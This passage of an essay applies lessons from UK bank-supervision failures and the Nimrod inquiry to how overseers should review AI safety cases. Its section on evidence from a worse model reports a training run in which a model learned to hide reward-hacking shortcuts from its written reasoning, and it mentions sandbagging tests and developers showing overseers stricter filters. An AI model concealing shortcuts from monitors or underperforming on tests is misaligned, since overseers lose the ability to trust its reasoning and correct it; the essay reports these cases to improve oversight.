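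The FSA did not need to approve the takeover and had no set procedure for examining one. Its philosophy encouraged supervisors to rely on what senior managers and directors told them about strategy. The FSA carried out a full ARROW assessment of RBS between April and September 2007, while the bid was under way, but in its letter to the board that October it said little about the deal's risks. Around the same time, it concluded that RBS would have trouble getting cash only in an extreme scenario, which it considered "very unlikely". Within about a year, RBS was relying on emergency support from the Bank of England.

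Supervisors did little analysis of the quality of RBS's loans. The bank went on to lose £32.5 billion on loans and advances between 2007 and 2010, compared with £17.7 billion on trading in credit. The FSA had also deliberately given low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due. It had recognised weaknesses in its liquidity rules in 2003 but decided in 2004 not to pursue changes to them on its own.

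In August 2007 the FSA had six people supervising RBS. By 2011 it had 23, with more specialists to call on. The FSA's lighter supervision of banks that looked well run probably does not explain the whole difference. Politicians wanted a "light touch", and low staffing was something to be proud of at the time. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman assured the prime minister that the agency used only a fraction of the resources American regulators applied to banks of similar size and importance.

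### A fault of design

If every supervisor in the two cases had done exactly what the FSA expected, Northern Rock's team would have kept records, entered new risks in the database and reassessed the bank as it grew. It might still have missed the danger, but it would have had several more chances to see it. Very little would have changed at RBS, because the FSA found that the team there had largely done what senior management wanted, with the people it had. The one clear exception was how the team confirmed the bank's capital position in March 2008. Better training or closer line management would not have fixed the weak supervision of RBS, because supervisors were under instructions to trust the bank's processes.

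The review team questioned some judgements that were in line with FSA practice, such as not setting up a dedicated group to examine the ABN AMRO bid. It also found that supervisors had rightly identified concerns that the chief executive was dominant and that the board did not challenge him enough. They followed these up as much as FSA practice then required, which was less than the agency thought appropriate by 2011.

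Impact scoring did not prevent any of this. ARROW had correctly identified both banks as firms whose failure would do a lot of damage, but a high-impact label did not guarantee much scrutiny. A supervisor can rank firms by consequence and still examine the top ones lightly if the minimum level of scrutiny is low or if a good impression can reduce it.

Ireland had a similar problem. Patrick Honohan, then governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, reported in 2010 on the banking crisis that had led the Irish government to guarantee its banks' debts in 2008. He found that supervisors had concentrated on whether banks had suitable governance and risk-management processes, and had not done enough to assess the banks' risks independently. They should have worried most about how much the banks had lent against property, because even a well-organised credit committee can approve too many property loans.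 The Irish regulator had favoured broad principles over detailed rules, much as the FSA had, so his report is not fully independent confirmation of the British findings, but it suggests that the mistake was not peculiar to one agency. The Central Bank of Ireland introduced PRISM, with its fixed minimum of supervision for high-impact firms, a year after his report.

### Whether closer supervision would have saved the banks

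Investigators studied these banks because they failed. The FSA had roughly 100 firms in its top impact band in the early 2000s, and most of them did not collapse. Some presumably looked well run, got lighter supervision and were in fact well run. Without knowing how many, nobody can tell from Northern Rock and RBS how much lighter supervision raised the risk of failure. RBS was also probably one of the five large retail banks that had far more meetings than Northern Rock, in which case it failed despite them.

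The rules on capital and liquidity would have limited even a very attentive supervisor. The review team found no evidence that RBS had breached its minimum capital requirement. It estimated that under the stricter rules regulators agreed after the crisis, RBS's main capital ratio at the end of 2007 would have been about 2%, compared with the 9.5% that the largest banks now need in normal times to pay dividends freely. On the later liquidity standard, RBS would have scored between 18% and 32% in August 2008 against a requirement of 100%, a shortfall of at least £125 billion in easily sold assets. More examiners could have pointed out these shortfalls, but they would have been asking RBS to do far more than the law required. The FSA considered its supervision less important to the failure than these rules. Its chairman wrote in the foreword that the new capital standards would have prevented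 RBS from launching the ABN AMRO bid at all.

The FSA similarly said that acceptable supervision would not necessarily have changed the outcome at Northern Rock. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, thought this was impossible to judge. The House of Commons Treasury Committee held the bank's directors mainly responsible for its difficulties because they had chosen a reckless business model. Closer supervision could have helped only if supervisors had spotted the bank's dependence on market funding and then persuaded or forced it to grow more slowly while it was profitable. The FSA admitted that if it had proposed tougher measures before the summer of 2007, people would have complained that it was being heavy-handed.

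Both accounts also come from the agency that was at fault. In 2008 the FSA had reason to prefer an explanation that left its philosophy intact. By 2011 it had a new chairman, who had arrived just before RBS failed, and the government was replacing the agency, so its leaders had less to lose by admitting that the old philosophy was wrong. The later account is more convincing on this point because only it can explain how a team that mostly followed its instructions still failed to challenge one of the country's largest banks.

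### The Federal Reserve's principles of 2025 and 2026

In an October 2025 Federal Reserve memo, *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Aiken and Williams (2025) told supervisory staff not to let "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" distract them from a bank's material financial risks. The instruction covers only shortcomings that do not threaten a bank's safety and soundness, so an examiner can still object to missing records if they hide a serious problem. Aiken and Williams also asked staff to devote relatively more resources to large, complex and systemically important banks.

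So far, the FSA's experience supports the Federal Reserve. British supervisors had focused too much on processes and too little on capital, liquidity and loan quality, and the FSA's reforms moved them towards those three subjects.

But under other parts of the memo, examiners rely more on banks, notably on their internal auditors. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) revised the instructions in April 2026. The table compares the two versions, using "warning" for what the Federal Reserve calls a matter requiring attention.

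| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about safety and soundness | Give priority to problems that could materially affect the bank's finances | Issue only for a significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or significant harm already done |
| Enforcement over unsafe practices | New standard to follow | Requires an abnormal probability of abnormal harm, or abnormal harm already done |
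| Confirming that a bank has fixed a problem | Rely on internal audit if its rating is satisfactory | Assess internal audit's confirmation, and rely on it if satisfactory |
| After closing the matter | Monitor whether the fix lasts | Do not test whether it lasts, but issue a new warning if it turns out not to |
| Problems the bank finds itself | No special treatment | Normally a nonbinding observation, if the bank promptly starts a reasonable fix |

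The last row resembles the regulatory dividend, since a bank gets milder treatment for being open about its problems. But the FSA rewarded good behaviour by looking less closely, while this provision reduces the formal consequences of a problem that supervisors already know about. It may help them learn about more problems, if banks have less to fear from reporting them. Relying on internal audit is closer to the old dividend, because it replaces some of the supervisor's own testing with the bank's. The April version at least tells staff to judge each confirmation individually, where the earlier one let them rely on the audit department's rating.

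Both memos also restrict horizontal reviews, in which examiners look at the same subject at several large banks at once. Staff may carry one out only if a senior official decides that its benefits outweigh its costs. This would save banks and examiners a lot of work, but it would also make it harder to notice when one bank is unlike the others. The FSA's auditors thought comparing banks in this way might have exposed Northern Rock's funding.

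Under the new test for warnings, Guynn and Williams require the probability and the harm each to be significant, so a huge loss cannot make up for a small probability, as it could in a calculation of expected harm. Applied to RBS's funding in autumn 2007, the April memo would count a large outflow of cash in a short time as significant harm. But the FSA thought such an outflow very unlikely, and an examiner who shared that view could not have issued a warning, however large the loss might be. The examiner could still have made a nonbinding observation or passed the concern up to managers, and the vice chair for supervision can allow exceptions.

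The test also measures harm to the bank's own finances, not the harm its failure would do to others. The memo does list threats to US financial stability among the things supervisors should look for, but two banks with the same weakness would face the same test for a warning even if one were a hundred times larger. Staff also need enough evidence to make their estimates plausible. This requirement reasonably protects banks from arbitrary criticism, but it is hardest to meet early on, before a risk has produced any losses.

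### Sharper supervision or lost warnings

When the Federal Reserve (2025) released the first memo, Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said that the approach "is not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it. In *Fed wins banking industry praise for new guidelines on supervision* (Rugaber and Sweet, 2025), the head of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, agrees, arguing that banks are most resilient when examiners put material financial risks ahead of box-ticking. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in a practice that serves financial companies, welcome the April version in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*. They note that its enforcement standard meets or exceeds what many in the industry had asked for, and suggest that closing matters promptly could prevent a build-up of unresolved warnings like the one before the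 bank failures of 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank's.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, thinks growing pressure to weaken supervision will make it harder for examiners to act before risks build up too far. He also objects to a plan to cut the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff by about 30%, which he expects to slow supervisors down and leave them less able to look ahead.

The disagreement is largely about whether weak management shows up before financial losses do. At RBS it sometimes did. Supervisors were concerned about a dominant chief executive and a compliant board before most of the losses occurred. Nobody could have quantified these concerns as financial risks, so an examiner following the April memo might have had to leave them as an observation. Checking more of RBS's formal processes would have revealed little, because they looked acceptable. The useful warning came from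 judging how people behaved, which requires time and access to them. The FSA decided to examine financial risks more closely and nearly quadrupled its RBS team, while the Federal Reserve wants a similar focus from fewer people.

*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, by the Harvard law professor Tarullo, gives each side some support. Tarullo thinks supervision is likely to fail when an agency's leaders prefer light supervision and cut its resources. But he finds that it also fails periodically under leaders who want it to be strong. The shortcomings before the 2023 bank failures lasted several years, under appointees of both parties. One reason he gives is that agencies make examiners' work more systematic to keep track of them, which can discourage examiners from using their judgement and burden banks with pointless demands. This fits Bowman's complaint about paperwork quite well, but a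 stricter test for warnings won't necessarily encourage examiners to use more judgement.

The policy has since spread to the other two federal bank regulators. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised similar standards. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, these put material financial risks ahead of concerns about process and documentation. The standards also limit supervisory lookbacks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). Sanneh's later article, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026), says that banks now have more of the responsibility for managing downside risk. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a third version dated 24 September, provides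 guidance on further issues.

It is too early to tell from bank failures who is right, and supervisors' ratings don't help much. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve now considers about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Federal Reserve revised its rating system in between, so some banks may have moved up without changing how they operate. A supervisor who used the ratings to decide where to look would now examine those banks less closely.

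## What a well-produced safety case shows

RBS followed a proper process before it bought ABN AMRO, but supervisors who checked the process learned very little about whether the purchase was wise. A reviewer of an AI safety case can make the same mistake, because the easiest thing to judge is how well the developer has written it. Documentation quality consists of presentation, which is how clear and persuasive the document is, and completeness, which is whether it deals with every important way the system could fail. The strength of the evidence and the actual safety of the system are separate matters.

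### One argument, four ways to change it

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot to anyone with a free account, and argues that it won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The argument has three steps:

1. A filter blocks requests for help with dangerous biology. Testers sent 1,000 such requests and the filter blocked them all.
2. Users can't get around the filter. Specialists made 30 attempts to disguise a request and none worked.
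3. Nobody can run the model without the filter. A security firm tried to steal the model and failed.

The developer could improve the presentation by hiring an editor, adding a diagram and linking every claim to its source, but the three steps, the tests and the chatbot would stay the same.

Suppose the developer never thought about theft and left out step 3. The other two steps would read just as well, and the tests behind them would be just as good. The chatbot would be just as safe, since leaving a step out of a document doesn't make a model easier to steal. But the case would be incomplete, because it would give readers no reason to believe one of the claims its conclusion depends on.

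The same wording can also describe much weaker or stronger evidence. "Specialists found no way around the filter" is true whether they made 30 attempts or 3,000. If every attempt has the same independent chance of working, 30 failures rule out only success rates above about 10%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 3,000 failures, and even at that rate a group making 10,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. Both limits also assume that real attackers are no more inventive than the specialists.

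Finally, two chatbots could pass the same tests even though one has a weakness the tests missed. Their safety cases would be identical, with equally strong evidence, but one chatbot would still be dangerous. Stronger evidence, unlike better editing, makes this less likely.

Reviewers can judge a safety case's presentation just by reading it. Judging its completeness takes some knowledge of how such systems fail, and judging its evidence means finding out how the developer ran the tests, or repeating them. Nobody can directly observe that a system will stay safe. Reviewers may therefore be tempted to treat good presentation as a sign of completeness, sound evidence and safety.

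Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, define "probative blindness" as a safety activity giving people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. They note that regulators usually assume an activity meant to demonstrate safety would have revealed any danger. A reviewer can check that assumption for each item in a safety case. A specialist who made 3,000 attempts to get past a filter would probably have found out if it was weak, but an editor would have improved the document just as much if the filter were useless.

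### What reviewers gain from an explicit argument

According to Redmill's *Safety Cases* (2014), engineers in the 1980s defined a safety case as the answer to three questions: what could go wrong, why won't it, and what if it did? A developer can publish hundreds of pages of test results without answering the second question. Kelly's *Safety Cases* (2011) lists this among the reasons for requiring an explicit argument. Reviewers, who know less about the product than the developer does, struggle to tell whether anything is missing when the evidence is scattered and nobody has written down the reasoning.

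In the chatbot example, a reviewer who asks what the conclusion depends on can notice that the developer has left out theft. A reviewer given only a folder of filter tests would first have to work out what argument the tests were supposed to support. Buhl and colleagues think writing out the argument also helps developers test their own assessment of the risks.

An explicit argument also gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a user who got weapons advice past the filter. An undercutting challenge disputes whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the developer might have trained the filter on the same 1,000 requests that the testers later used. The filter might still work well, but the test would be weak evidence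 of that. Reviewers without access to the model can often make the second kind of challenge if the developer tells them enough about how it ran the tests.

The main alternative to a safety case is for the regulator to specify what the developer must do. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software without explaining why meeting them makes it safe. The guidelines have a very good record. Rushby reports that, as of 2015, nobody had traced a serious aircraft incident to faulty software, leaving aside software that correctly followed mistaken requirements. But this record comes from long experience with similar aircraft, so it is less useful for judging a new kind of system. AI developers change their models and safety methods every few months, so a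 fixed list would soon be out of date. A safety case lets developers use whatever methods suit the system, as long as they can justify their choices.

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work on safety cases at the University of York, and in *Safety Cases* they call the evidence for the method's value poor. Most of that evidence consists of interviews with practitioners and accounts of successful projects. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, so it is more useful to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

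In a 2003 review of the UK's offshore oil and gas rules, the consultancy Vectra concluded that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards, largely because the companies had to review their operations systematically, which some had never done before (quoted in Wilkinson, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). If this is the main benefit, it comes from preparing the case, and a company that has someone else do that work can miss it.

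### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry that reported in 2009, examined how the aircraft's safety case, completed 18 months before the accident, had missed the danger.

The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, said that none of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had helped to write it and very few knew it existed. Officials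 signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

The safety case was badly incomplete. According to Haddon-Cave, it had not closed off or properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees. A reviewer might have found these gaps without testing anything, by checking how each hazard on the list had been handled.

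The people involved seem not to have looked very hard, because they thought they knew the answer. The inquiry found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s too, but people had come to see the leaks as normal.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems, which he called "paper safety", in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices and partly for what he called the "thud factor". They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check the process of writing a safety case rather than its substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking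 what was happening on the railway.

Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases. He calls them invaluable when people use them properly, and his inquiry concluded that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. He wanted the armed services to write their own, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who use and repair the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would stop assuming the system was safe.

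An overseer who gave lighter scrutiny to companies with impressive documents would encourage the opposite of what Haddon-Cave asked for. Developer A's 300 pages would get lighter scrutiny than developer B's 20, although B's might be closer to what he wanted. Brevity doesn't show that a system is safe either. The inquiry studied one aircraft because it had crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how often a bad safety case leads to an accident.

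### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks even careful writers of safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Because they set out to argue that a system is safe, they naturally look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence that doesn't. Her 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is the best-known critique of the method. According to Hawkins, she also says that companies often write the case after they have finished the system, when it is too late to change the design cheaply, and that they may treat it purely as paperwork. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to keep confirmation bias out of a safety case.

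Leveson added two practical objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She doubted that the US government could find regulators able to evaluate these arguments, or would pay for enough of them. She also wrote that some companies wanted safety cases as a way to escape detailed rules and write whatever they liked. Her evidence was calls from officials, company lawyers and engineers, so it is hard to know how common this was. She preferred required procedures because a company that must follow them can't choose which evidence the regulator sees.

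Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, disagreed with her about procedures. He argued that any system in which developers supply the evidence is open to confirmation bias. A company can hold a required review and keep a thorough record of it even if the review found nothing useful. He seems to be right that procedures only partly solve the problem, because they limit a company's choice of tests but can't ensure that it runs them well.

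Chambers also wrote that if a company's documents look bad, it doesn't have the right people, and the regulator should move in. He did not suggest that regulators should relax when the documents look good. This is a reasonable way to use documentation quality, and it fits the approach of setting a minimum level of scrutiny and adding to it when there are bad signs.

Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's offshore safety rules as a regulator, accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem. He considers the Nimrod case a seriously flawed example of the method, and thinks Leveson gave it too much weight. He also disputes her statement that industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because she gave no source for it. He thinks a capable regulator can counter confirmation bias by rigorously challenging what the company has written, and says the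 UK and Australia already work this way.

This is a good defence of safety cases, but a poor reason to scrutinise a company less when it has written a good one. If the regulator's challenge corrects the bias, then challenging less leaves more of the bias in place. Wilkinson and Leveson both rely on people who can tell whether an argument is sound, and such people are scarce. The two disagree mainly about whether a government can get enough of them.

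Another contributor to the mailing list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, was less worried about the reviewers. He worked with six to twelve professional assessors and saw no difference between how they approached safety cases and how others assessed civil aircraft. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that good assessors don't have to accept the developer's framing.

Hawkins tries to deal with the bias while the developer is still writing. In his method, the developer adds one layer of the argument, then looks for reasons it might be wrong before adding the next. Independent reviewers examine the result later. He demonstrates the method on a simplified insulin pump, whose hazards include blood sugar that is too low or too high. The example makes the method clear, but finding out whether developers challenge themselves as hard as an outsider would requires trials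 on real projects.

### How much confidence an AI safety case can support

Safety cases usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses how likely such a claim is to be true. It applies the Assurance 2.0 method to an argument that a model is too limited to be useful for cyberattacks. Reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound and complete. They then try to express their confidence in the conclusion as a probability, which can help a developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work.

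Small doubts about individual steps can add up to a large doubt about the whole argument. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of the three steps in the chatbot argument, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such steps, it would be about 60%.

These figures are a long way from the targets that safety cases may have to meet. The example from Buhl and colleagues allowed a catastrophe a chance of less than one in ten million per year. Suppose there is a 14% chance that the argument is wrong somewhere, and that if it is wrong, the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 10,000. The risk from a mistaken argument alone is then:

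0.14 × 1/10,000 = about 1 in 70,000 per year

This is about 140 times the target. To meet the target, the reviewer would have to be at least 99.9% sure of the whole argument. The 1 in 10,000 is invented, and a lower figure would make the target easier to reach, but most of the risk in a case like this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The developer's own risk estimate, however low, leaves out that possibility unless someone has added it.

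It is also unclear where a figure like 95% would come from. Rushby, who is more optimistic about using probabilities than many of his colleagues, still concludes that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. Two competent reviewers of the same chatbot case could reasonably assign 95% and 70% to the same step.

The evidence itself is often weak. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 standard tests of AI safety and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. They recommend that researchers map which risks they can and can't measure, and report results as probabilities that relate to real-world harm. A developer may cite such a test honestly and describe it accurately, yet learn little about how the model will behave in use. The problem gets worse for more capable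 models. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

Outside testers can strengthen the evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. It also covers whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them, and lists the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

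A list of assumptions makes it easier to judge whether a safety case's argument is complete, and independent tests give readers stronger reasons to believe particular claims. But someone who tests a model for dangerous biology skills may not check whether the developer's conclusion follows from all the results together. An overseer needs people to do both jobs, and the second requires reading the whole argument with some suspicion.

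### Whether reviewers can judge substance

A reviewer who tries to look past the presentation may still be unable to judge the substance. The closest evidence for AI safety comes from research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. It also measured how often the researchers agreed with each other.

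An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals. For each research question, four researchers scored a set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussion, counting only cases where a researcher felt strongly confident. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and the researchers agreed with the answer key on an estimated 77% of them.

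The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points. Most of the others scored close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models on general agent benchmarks.

Choosing a promising research project is different from deciding whether a deployed system is safe. Nobody knows yet which proposals would have led to good research, so the test measures agreement, not correctness. The conditions were also far from those of a serious review. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

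Even so, the results should make an overseer cautious about trusting one reader's impression. The 77% applies to pairs with a clear gap in quality, and judging a safety case that is slightly too weak to justify deployment is more like judging a pair with a small gap. Some of the researchers' disagreements were about substance, such as how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text. Discussion can correct misreadings fairly easily, so an overseer could have two people review a case separately and then discuss their conclusions.

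Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals addressed the same question, AI models paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. An AI reviewer with this habit might approve a safety case because the developer had neatly answered every question on the regulator's form, including any that the regulator should have asked differently. Developers could also revise their documents until a reviewing model approved them, which is harder to do with a human reviewer who reads the case once.

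### When AI writes the documents

Until recently, a long and well-organised safety case at least showed that somebody had spent a lot of time on it. Developer B could now use a model to expand its 20-page safety case to 300 pages in an afternoon, with a reference for every claim.

This could improve the substance too. A developer might overlook theft until a model lists it as a risk, and then hire a security firm. But the Vectra review found that companies benefited from having to think through their own operations. They lose that benefit if a model writes the analysis and nobody checks it. Haddon-Cave objected to consultants writing safety cases for aircraft they had never visited, and a developer can make the same mistake with a language model for much less than £400,000.

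A simple calculation shows how AI help with writing affects document quality as a signal of safety. The figures in the first two rows are invented. They assume that 80% of developers have safe systems, and that AI improves documents more for developers with unsafe systems, because a larger share of them wrote poor documents before.

| | Before AI writing | With AI writing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with safe systems who submit good documents | 90% | 99% |
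| Developers with unsafe systems who submit good documents | 60% | 97% |
| Chance that a system with good documents is safe | 86% | 80% |
| Chance that a system with poor documents is safe | 50% | 57% |
| Developers who submit poor documents | 16% | 1.4% |

Without AI writing, good documents raise the reviewer's confidence that the system is safe only from 80% to 86%, because many unsafe systems have good documents too. Poor documents are more informative and lower it to 50%, which fits Chambers's advice. With AI writing, good documents barely change the reviewer's confidence. Poor documents are still a bad sign, but developers rarely submit them.

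Questioning a developer's staff in person is better than requiring a video in which an author explains the safety case, because the author might just read out a script that a model wrote. An engineer who ran the filter tests should be able to explain why the specialists stopped after 30 attempts and what they would have tried next. If nobody at the company can answer, the overseer has learned something it might not have learned from the 300 pages. But these interviews take time with each developer, and an overseer who has already decided on a light review because the documents were good may never ask.

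### Cleaner evidence from a worse model

The examples so far were of documents that looked better than the evidence behind them. The evidence itself can also start to look better while the system gets worse, even if no one intends to mislead.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts.

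Cheng (2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

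Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start of training, and that the 26% rise is a fair guide to how that number changed. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have found 888 of them. By the end of training there would be 1,260, of which the reader could find about 801. The reader would see a fall of about 10% when the true number had risen by 26%, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459. Someone who only searched for suspicious words would see a fall of 61%.

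A developer could accurately report that 61% in a very well-presented safety case, perhaps with a section on reward hacking, and satisfy a reviewer who was checking for completeness. But the model's reasoning had become a less reliable guide to what it was doing, and its behaviour had probably got worse.

This was a small run that was not part of any model Google released, and shortcuts in training are far from a catastrophe. Google also published the result itself, citing it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google found the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions and checking against a second run. An outside overseer would need the same access to do this.

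## The argument for setting depth by consequence

No overseer could check every developer as closely as Google checked its own training run. The argument for concentrating such work on the deployments that could do the most harm, however good their documents are, has five premises:

1. Scrutiny is scarce, so examining one deployment deeply means examining others less.
2. The loss from missing a flaw grows with the consequence of the deployment.
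3. Developers control what goes into their documents.
4. Reviewers can't reliably infer from those documents how likely a system is to fail.
5. Rewarding good documents with lighter scrutiny draws effort into documents and away from safety.

If all five claims are true, the overseer should set a minimum depth of oversight based on the consequences of deployment. Probability is still relevant, as the argument is only that a developer's own documents are a poor way to estimate it.

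### Scarce scrutiny and unequal losses

The easiest premise to accept is that oversight resources are scarce. Toronto Centre's *Risk-Based Supervision* (2018) starts from the observation that financial supervisors have limited resources and must prioritise rigorously. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives examples of how limited government inspection can be. In 1969, US government inspectors examined only 5.5% of the securities dealers who did not belong to the industry's own association, while the association had inspected 45% of its members the year before. At one drug factory in Australia, the government sent one inspector for one day a year, while the parent company sent three inspectors for over a week, twice a year.

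AI companies have the same problem when they test their own systems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that they have to ration red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It suggests that an AI could reasonably allocate this effort, provided it explains its choices and a person approves any very large shift. AI may also make testing cheaper, which would let an overseer raise the minimum level of testing for everyone. But AI models have so far been poor at judging proposals for safety research, so people who can tell whether a safety argument is sound will probably remain scarce for a while.

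The premise about losses is nearly true by definition, but the loss may grow more slowly than the number of users. If a chatbot with fifty million users gives wrong drug doses, someone will probably complain within days, while a few hundred users of a specialist tool might not notice for a year. Early discovery helps much less when a single failure does most of the damage, as it would if the chatbot helped someone make a weapon.

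### Control over the evidence

Developers choose what to write in their own documents, and Braithwaite's research on drug companies suggests how they might use that choice. He concluded that the companies kept two kinds of records, one that made clear to insiders who was to blame for a problem and another that obscured it for outsiders. One American executive told him that staff were to answer only the questions government inspectors asked.

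An overseer can get around this by doing its own inspections, but companies can influence those too. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of economic research on enforcement, describes how a polluter might invest in "uninspectability". The polluter could add clean but useless sections to a factory, so that an inspector who samples a few places is less likely to pick a dirty one. US inspectors have to begin from outside the fence, so a company could also buy more land to keep the inspectors' sensors at a distance. An AI developer might similarly give the overseer a test version with stricter filters than its customers get.

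In Heyes's own model of this behaviour, more frequent inspections lead companies to make their operations harder to inspect, while more thorough inspections lead them to make their operations more transparent. The result depends on the assumption that companies gain less from hiding things when inspections are more thorough. If that assumption holds, a few thorough inspections are better than many shallow ones, and an overseer with a fixed budget has even more reason to choose carefully which deployments get them.

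### What happens when documents earn rewards

In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began requiring drug-testing laboratories to have internal quality units that report problems to management. Ayres and Braithwaite describe the dispute that followed over whether the agency should read the reports. Companies argued that if it did, the units would stop being frank and their reports would turn into public relations. The companies had an obvious interest in secrecy, but the FDA was persuaded, and its inspectors agreed not to ask for the findings in routine inspections. The agency accepted that reading the reports would make them less informative, even if it offered no reward for good ones.

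In a model by the economist Kambhu, which Heyes also describes, tightening a pollution limit can increase pollution. A company that breaks the limit can reduce its fine either by polluting less or by paying lawyers to argue the fine down. A tighter limit raises the possible fine and makes lawyers a better investment, so the company may spend more on them and pollute more. A developer seeking lighter scrutiny has a similar choice between doing safety work and improving its documentation. If $2 million of safety work and $50,000 of editing would earn the same reduction in scrutiny, a developer who cares only about that reduction will pay for the editing.

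*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that when misconduct is profitable and deterrence is weak, reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase total harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable. Reducing scrutiny is not the same as reducing fines, but it could have the same effect if it lowers a careless developer's chance of getting caught.

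Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argues that punishments are more useful to regulators than rewards, because companies learn to game the rewards. He makes an exception for informal rewards such as praise and letters of recognition, which he finds fairly consistently useful. He thinks other rewards can work if the regulator can measure performance easily and transparently, and if the company is weak compared with the regulator and cannot subvert the system. The safety of a new AI model is hard to measure, and the leading developers are not weak.

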